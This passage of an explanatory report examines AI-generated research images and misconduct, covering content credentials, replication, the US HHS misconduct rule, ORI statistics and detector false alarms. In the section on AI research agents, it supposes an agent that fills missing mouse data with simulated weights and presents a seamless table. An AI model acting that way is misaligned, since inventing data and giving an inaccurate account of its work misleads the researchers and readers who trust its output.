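If the imager attached Content Credentials to an image, they would give the same protection as a signed file, and a complete record would also list the edits made to produce the figure. Credentials first added in Photoshop would cover only what happened from then on.

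None of the schemes would detect a blot made from the wrong sample, because the imager would still record and sign an image of a real membrane. Signed dates might, however, reveal that an author had reused a blot from an earlier experiment.

### Replication and less perfect pictures

Repeating the experiment could reveal that a result was false even if every file was genuine. Besford and Faria's team recommends replication studies of highly cited papers that announce new materials. Faria told Chemistry World that publishing replications alongside high-impact papers could uncover honest mistakes as well as misconduct. A failed replication would not show whether the cause was a mistake, misconduct or a difference in how the second laboratory did the experiment.

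Money for such studies is hard to find. Rossner suggested that nearly guaranteeing publication might persuade researchers to do them, but conceded that this might not work for less prominent journals. He opposes a larger programme, arguing in Retraction Watch's *NIH-funded replication studies are not the answer to the reproducibility crisis* that it would be neither effective nor efficient for the US National Institutes of Health to systematically repeat preclinical research. Szabo, in *In defense of direct replication studies (if they even need defending)*, calls this a "peculiar view of reproducibility". Rossner's two positions are compatible, because checking a few influential papers costs far less than checking a whole field.

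Besford and Faria's team also wants journals and reviewers to stop pressing authors for perfect images. Besford gave the example of a paper about chains of nanoparticles, whose conclusions can still be valid if the picture shows a few loose particles. The pressure affects blots too. A senior researcher told Jones that a published blot may be a very atypical one that someone "spent three months getting".

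Accepting untidy pictures would give honest researchers less reason to clean them up, but it wouldn't stop a forger, who can ask an image generator for a few loose particles. Kroon and colleagues recommend sharing the source data for every repeat of a blot, not only the best one. Readers could then see how typical the published blot was, and a forger would have to produce a whole set of images that agreed with one another and with the reported measurements.

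## Misconduct inquiries and trust when images prove less

A journal can retract a paper because a figure doesn't match its raw file, without deciding who was to blame. But a finding of research misconduct needs evidence of what a particular person did and knew. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the standard for research supported by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The revised rule applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026. Universities do most of the investigating, and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees them.

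The rule probably wouldn't cover the rat, the autism bicycle or the moved ruler, because their authors all worked in China. But an investigator applying its definitions would treat the three cases differently.

### What a finding requires

Research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. HHS defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Generating a blot and presenting it as an experimental result is fabrication, while reversing a real blot is falsification. The rat figure fits neither definition well, because it was not data or a result.

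ORI published guidance on generative AI in August 2026. According to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consultancy Ankura, ORI reasons similarly about references invented by a chatbot, which may fall outside the definition of fabrication unless they are themselves the data, as they can be in a literature review.

An institution must also show that the conduct departed significantly from the research community's accepted practices. Haihong E, a computer scientist in Beijing who develops detection tools, told Times Higher Education that researchers regard many image manipulations as "minor modifications", which helps explain why they are common. HHS defines accepted practices by professional codes, norms and funders' policies, so an edit isn't acceptable just because it is common.

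A finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Knowingly means with awareness of the act, and recklessly means with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. In the smoke-inhalation case, the authors said they had not known the journal's policies, but under these definitions they could still have made the edit knowingly. They would have a better defence if they didn't realise that the tool would redraw the numbers on the tape. That could be honest error, which the rule excludes from misconduct.

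Spector-Bagdady warns in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* that AI may increase unintentional fabrication and falsification, and wants standards set in advance. Clear standards would also make recklessness easier to prove, because an author who had read in them that AI image-sharpening tools can invent detail could hardly claim not to know the risk.

The institution must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a committee may be certain that a blot is false and still be unable to show which of eight co-authors changed it.

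### How a case proceeds

A PubPeer comment doesn't start a case until someone brings it directly to an official at the institution or HHS. The institution then assesses whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to identify possible evidence. If so, it opens an inquiry to gather preliminary facts, which should normally take no more than 90 days. If the inquiry supports a formal investigation, the institution opens one.

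The rule generally covers only misconduct within the six years before the allegation. There are exceptions if the author has since reused or cited the disputed material for their own potential benefit, or if there is a serious risk to public health. A detector developed in 2032 that could identify fakes from 2024 could still help journals retract papers, but it would often come too late for an ORI finding.

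Few cases end in a finding of misconduct. For 2025, ORI (2026) recorded 446 allegations and 147 new cases. It closed 127 cases: two with findings of misconduct, 43 with findings of no misconduct and 82 that it declined to pursue. It closed another 50 administratively. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* notes that ORI released three findings in 2021, when a spokesperson partly blamed pandemic closures and staffing. The number of findings therefore depends on the office's workload as well as on researchers' conduct, so it doesn't measure how much fraud occurred.

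A case from March 2026 shows that falsifying an image can count as misconduct even before the image is published. Retraction Watch reports in *Former Mount Sinai postdoc falsified images in grant updates, ORI says* that ORI found a researcher had intentionally falsified images in an unpublished manuscript and reported the results in two grant progress reports. Nothing in the article suggests that the researcher used AI.

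### When the records are missing

Investigators who doubt an image will ask for the original. Under the rule, its absence is evidence of misconduct if the accused person intentionally or knowingly destroyed the records after learning of the allegation, or if the person claims to have the records but refuses to provide them.

Neither situation covers an author who says that a hard drive failed years ago. HHS left institutions free to draw a negative conclusion in other circumstances if they can justify it. The burden of proof stays with the institution, so a forger may do better to claim that the files are lost than to hand over poorly faked ones. When Miyakawa asked for raw data, 21 groups withdrew their manuscripts, which gave an editor good reason for suspicion, but withdrawal alone would not prove misconduct.

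Generative AI also creates new records. A saved prompt to darken the third band would show both what the author did and what they wanted. An innocent author could likewise show investigators a prompt for larger labels only. Ankura points out that such evidence may be in personal accounts, temporary chat histories or an AI company's systems, where a university may struggle to recover it. ORI's guidance doesn't specify which AI materials institutions should keep.

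### Why a duplicate is better evidence than a score

In 2002, two scientists at Bell Labs noticed identical plots in separate papers co-authored by the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, who had grown careless and reused data. The University of Kent's *AI makes fraud scaleable* describes how their discovery exposed one of the most notorious frauds in physics.

A duplicated image is strong evidence because it is very unlikely to occur by chance. If each of 20 specks in a micrograph had a one-in-100 chance of matching a speck in an unrelated picture, and the matches were independent, all 20 would match by accident about once in 10⁴⁰ comparisons. Committee members can also check the match themselves by laying one panel over the other. If the two panels are labeled as different experiments, at least one label is false.

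A duplicated image doesn't establish who duplicated it or why. When the American Association for Cancer Research questioned authors about duplications, most said they were unintentional. Investigators have to check whether someone rotated or disguised the copy and whether duplication happened repeatedly, and they have to examine the laboratory's records.

Suspected AI images often leave investigators without evidence to start from. In The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science*, Bik describes seeing many western blots that don't look real but offer "no smoking gun". She doesn't think a strange appearance is enough evidence to write to an editor. An allegation based only on appearance would probably also fail ORI's test that it be credible and specific.

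Where fakes are rare, most flags from the free detectors would be wrong, even though a detector score looks more objective than an image's strange appearance. By Proofig's own figures for micrographs, however, about 99% of flagged images would be fake even if only 1% of all images were, which is far above the preponderance standard.

Even so, ORI tells institutions they need proof "beyond the use of AI detectors alone". This is sensible, because Proofig's numbers come from its own tests, and no score can show whether an experiment took place, who changed the picture or what that person knew. Ankura describes a detector's result as a lead that investigators must corroborate with research records, source files, witnesses and forensic analysis.

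### Accused authors and doubted images

*Guidance Needed for Using Artificial Intelligence to Screen Journal Submissions for Misconduct* (2025) warns that AI screening can increase the number of false or unsubstantiated allegations, and calls for careful review of every suspected case. The risk grows with the number of images screened. If each paper had ten images, the 47,363 papers that *Scientific Reports* published in 2025 would contain about 474,000. A detector that wrongly flagged one real image in 10,000 would raise about 47 false alarms, and one that wrongly flagged one in 100 would raise more than 4,700.

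Answering an allegation takes far longer than making one. HHS estimated that record-keeping and reporting under its rule would take 230 institutions about 221,000 hours a year, or 960 hours each. *Letter Mills* (Maier, 2026) describes a related problem, in which critics use AI to produce elaborate but mistaken objections to published papers and leave the authors to check them. The same could happen with images if a critic ran thousands of figures through a free detector and posted every high score.

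The rule limits disclosure of an accused person's identity until the institution makes a final decision. It also requires the institution, on request, to make reasonable efforts to restore the reputation of anyone it clears. The rule doesn't bind anonymous commenters, and a public accusation can come before any decision. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that Sweden's national misconduct committee dismissed a case brought against a professor of responsible AI over alleged signs of AI use in a book. That case concerned references and text, and no comparable ruling on a generated research image has emerged.

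*AI in research* (2026), from the publisher Frontiers, argues against treating every AI-related issue as misconduct. Similarly, the US agency NIH (2026) advises researchers to disclose specific image-editing processes and does not plan to raise concerns about responsible uses of AI. Disclosure can help an author's defence, according to Ankura, but doesn't rule out a finding of misconduct. An author who discloses using AI to invent missing data still departs from accepted practice if the paper treats those data as measurements.

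In *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, Li (2026) warns that people may dismiss a real image as fake when it challenges their beliefs, and readily accept a fabricated one that confirms them. Li's example of a real image that people might doubt is a photograph of Earth that astronauts took during the Artemis II mission in April 2026.

This could also help a guilty researcher. If a student gives investigators the original of a reversed blot, the accused supervisor could claim that the student generated the original. The two images alone might not settle the matter, but a dated copy on the imager would if the institution secured it before either person could change it. The rule requires institutions to keep secured evidence for seven years after the case ends.

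### What happens after a convincing fake appears

Nobody has yet documented an AI-generated research image misleading a line of later studies, so the evidence of such harm comes from older cases. *Science relies on honest observation* (Freethought Blogs, 2023) warns, in a passage about Bik's work, that other researchers will waste time and grant money pursuing invented results. The neuroscientist Thomas Südhof, quoted by ACSH, a US advocacy group, describes the immediate damage as "wasted NIH funding and wasted thinking in the field".

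A 2006 paper in *Nature* on Alzheimer's disease reported that a particular cluster of the protein amyloid-beta impaired memory in rats. The journal retracted it in 2024 over manipulated images, including western blots, after other papers had cited it more than 2,000 times. Many of those papers probably cited it only in passing, so the number doesn't measure how many experiments were wasted.

Some of the waste is hard to see because researchers often don't publish failed experiments. If ten laboratories each spend six months trying to build on a false result, they lose five years of work between them, and each may think it was the only one to fail.

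A false result can also enter a systematic review, which gathers the studies on a question and often averages their findings. If four honest studies find that a drug shrinks tumours by 10% and a fabricated one reports 60%, the simple average is 20%, double what the honest studies found. Reviewers usually give more weight to larger studies, but a forger can invent a large one. The fake photograph isn't part of the calculation, but it helps persuade the reviewers that the reported tumour weights are real.

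Removing suspicious papers is also difficult. Excluding every paper with image problems from a review of the animal studies of brain haemorrhage would remove 40% of the literature, including papers with innocent mistakes. Keeping them all would leave any fraudulent papers in the review.

AI tools that summarise the literature could spread a false result further. Many work mainly from text, so a tool may repeat a paper's claim that a drug lowers the level of a protein without examining the blot meant to show it. If the tool uses a copy of the paper stored before its retraction, it may keep presenting the result as sound.

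The ethicist David Resnik told NIEHS, the US environmental health institute where he works, that researchers may also mistake openly synthetic data for real data. He suggests watermarking synthetic data but doubts that this would be enough, since scientists still cite retracted papers that are clearly labeled. A micrograph generated to train software could likewise end up in a collection of real ones without anyone intending fraud.

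### Figures made by AI research agents

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now take a study from first idea to finished manuscript. In *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle*, Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) describe such systems as technically feasible but difficult to validate and oversee, and hold individual researchers responsible for the validity of the results. No published study appears to have measured how often an agent's plots disagree with its data, or how often a person checks them.

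Rerunning the code is a useful check, but it can miss made-up data. For example, an AI agent analysing tumour weights from 30 mice might be unable to open the file for six of them. To keep its program running, it might fill the gap with simulated weights and save all 30 values in one table. Running the plotting code on that table would reproduce the published chart exactly.

Someone would have to compare the table with the records of the experiment to find the fault. They could count the animals, trace a few points on the chart back to files from the scales, and ask how the program handled missing values. A peer reviewer often has only the manuscript and perhaps the final table, so this work falls mainly to the researchers named on the paper. An agent lets people new to a field produce a professional-looking figure, but Sadeghi and colleagues caution that such people may not know which questions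 to ask.

The agent can't take the blame, because the HHS rule defines the accused as an individual. The US National Science Foundation's policy, quoted in Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, states more explicitly that people can commit misconduct through tools, including AI-based ones. Under the HHS definitions, much would depend on whether the researcher was reckless. A researcher who knew that agents sometimes invent data and never opened the table would be in a weak position, while one who traced a sample of the points and happened to miss the simulated ones would have a better claim to honest error.

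### The dispute over trust

Li, who studies visual science communication, argues that scientific images carried authority partly because they were hard to make. Viewers judge an image by whether it looks technically sophisticated, comes from a trusted institution and fits what they already believe. AI makes sophisticated-looking images easy to produce, and images lose their link to an institution as they circulate online, so viewers are left to rely on their existing beliefs.

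This account of how trust could fail is plausible, but Li presents no survey showing that public trust in scientific images has fallen. Li's own research found that people familiar with AI tools were more likely to see disclosure as a sign of transparency, and that some rated clearly labelled AI content as more credible than unlabelled content. These findings support disclosing AI-made diagrams.

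Bik told Times Higher Education that photographs in a paper "are proof that the experiment happened". Researchers who favour open data and replication can reply that a published picture was never strong proof by itself, because authors were already choosing their best image, cropping most of the blot and sometimes using the wrong file. On this view, generative AI has exposed an old weakness, and the remedy is to check the data and repeat the important experiments. The disagreement goes back at least to 2022, when Chemistry World's *AI-generated images could make it almost impossible to detect fake papers* reported that some researchers feared deepfakes while others thought traditional manipulation was here to stay. David's review of papers from 2025 suggests that the second group was right at least that the older methods would persist.

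The reply is sound advice for scientists, but it understates how much readers rely on images. Most readers will never repeat an experiment or open its raw files, and people outside science usually can't. An image therefore matters, even as weak evidence, when it is the only evidence a reader can examine.

It also assumes that data are harder to fake than pictures, which may not stay true. In *How AI will end science fraud*, Schneider (2026) writes that chemists no longer need to stitch together fake spectra by hand, because AI tools can produce perfect-looking data, "even raw data, out of thin air". He adds that people can train AI to find tiny duplications in otherwise innocent-looking spectra, and asks whether the paper mills or the sleuths will win.

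Sholto David is hopeful about that contest. He told Ryan, in *The super sleuths trying to stop shoddy science*, that people cleverer than him are now studying and will be ready to catch the frauds that today's sleuths miss. AI may help them check far more papers than volunteers can. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025) predicts that such an audit would create its own problem of trust by showing that much published work is inconsequential and some is fraudulent. Disinformation campaigns could exploit both findings, so the article recommends giving the public a more realistic picture of scientific work beforehand.

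The researcher Mark Ziemann (2026) concluded from Schneider's essay that institutions should more strictly require researchers to keep laboratory notebooks. A language model could write a convincing notebook in an afternoon, so a notebook first produced after an accusation would prove little. A notebook that the institution had copied every week during the experiment would be much harder to invent, because the forger would have to plan the whole story before knowing what anyone would question.
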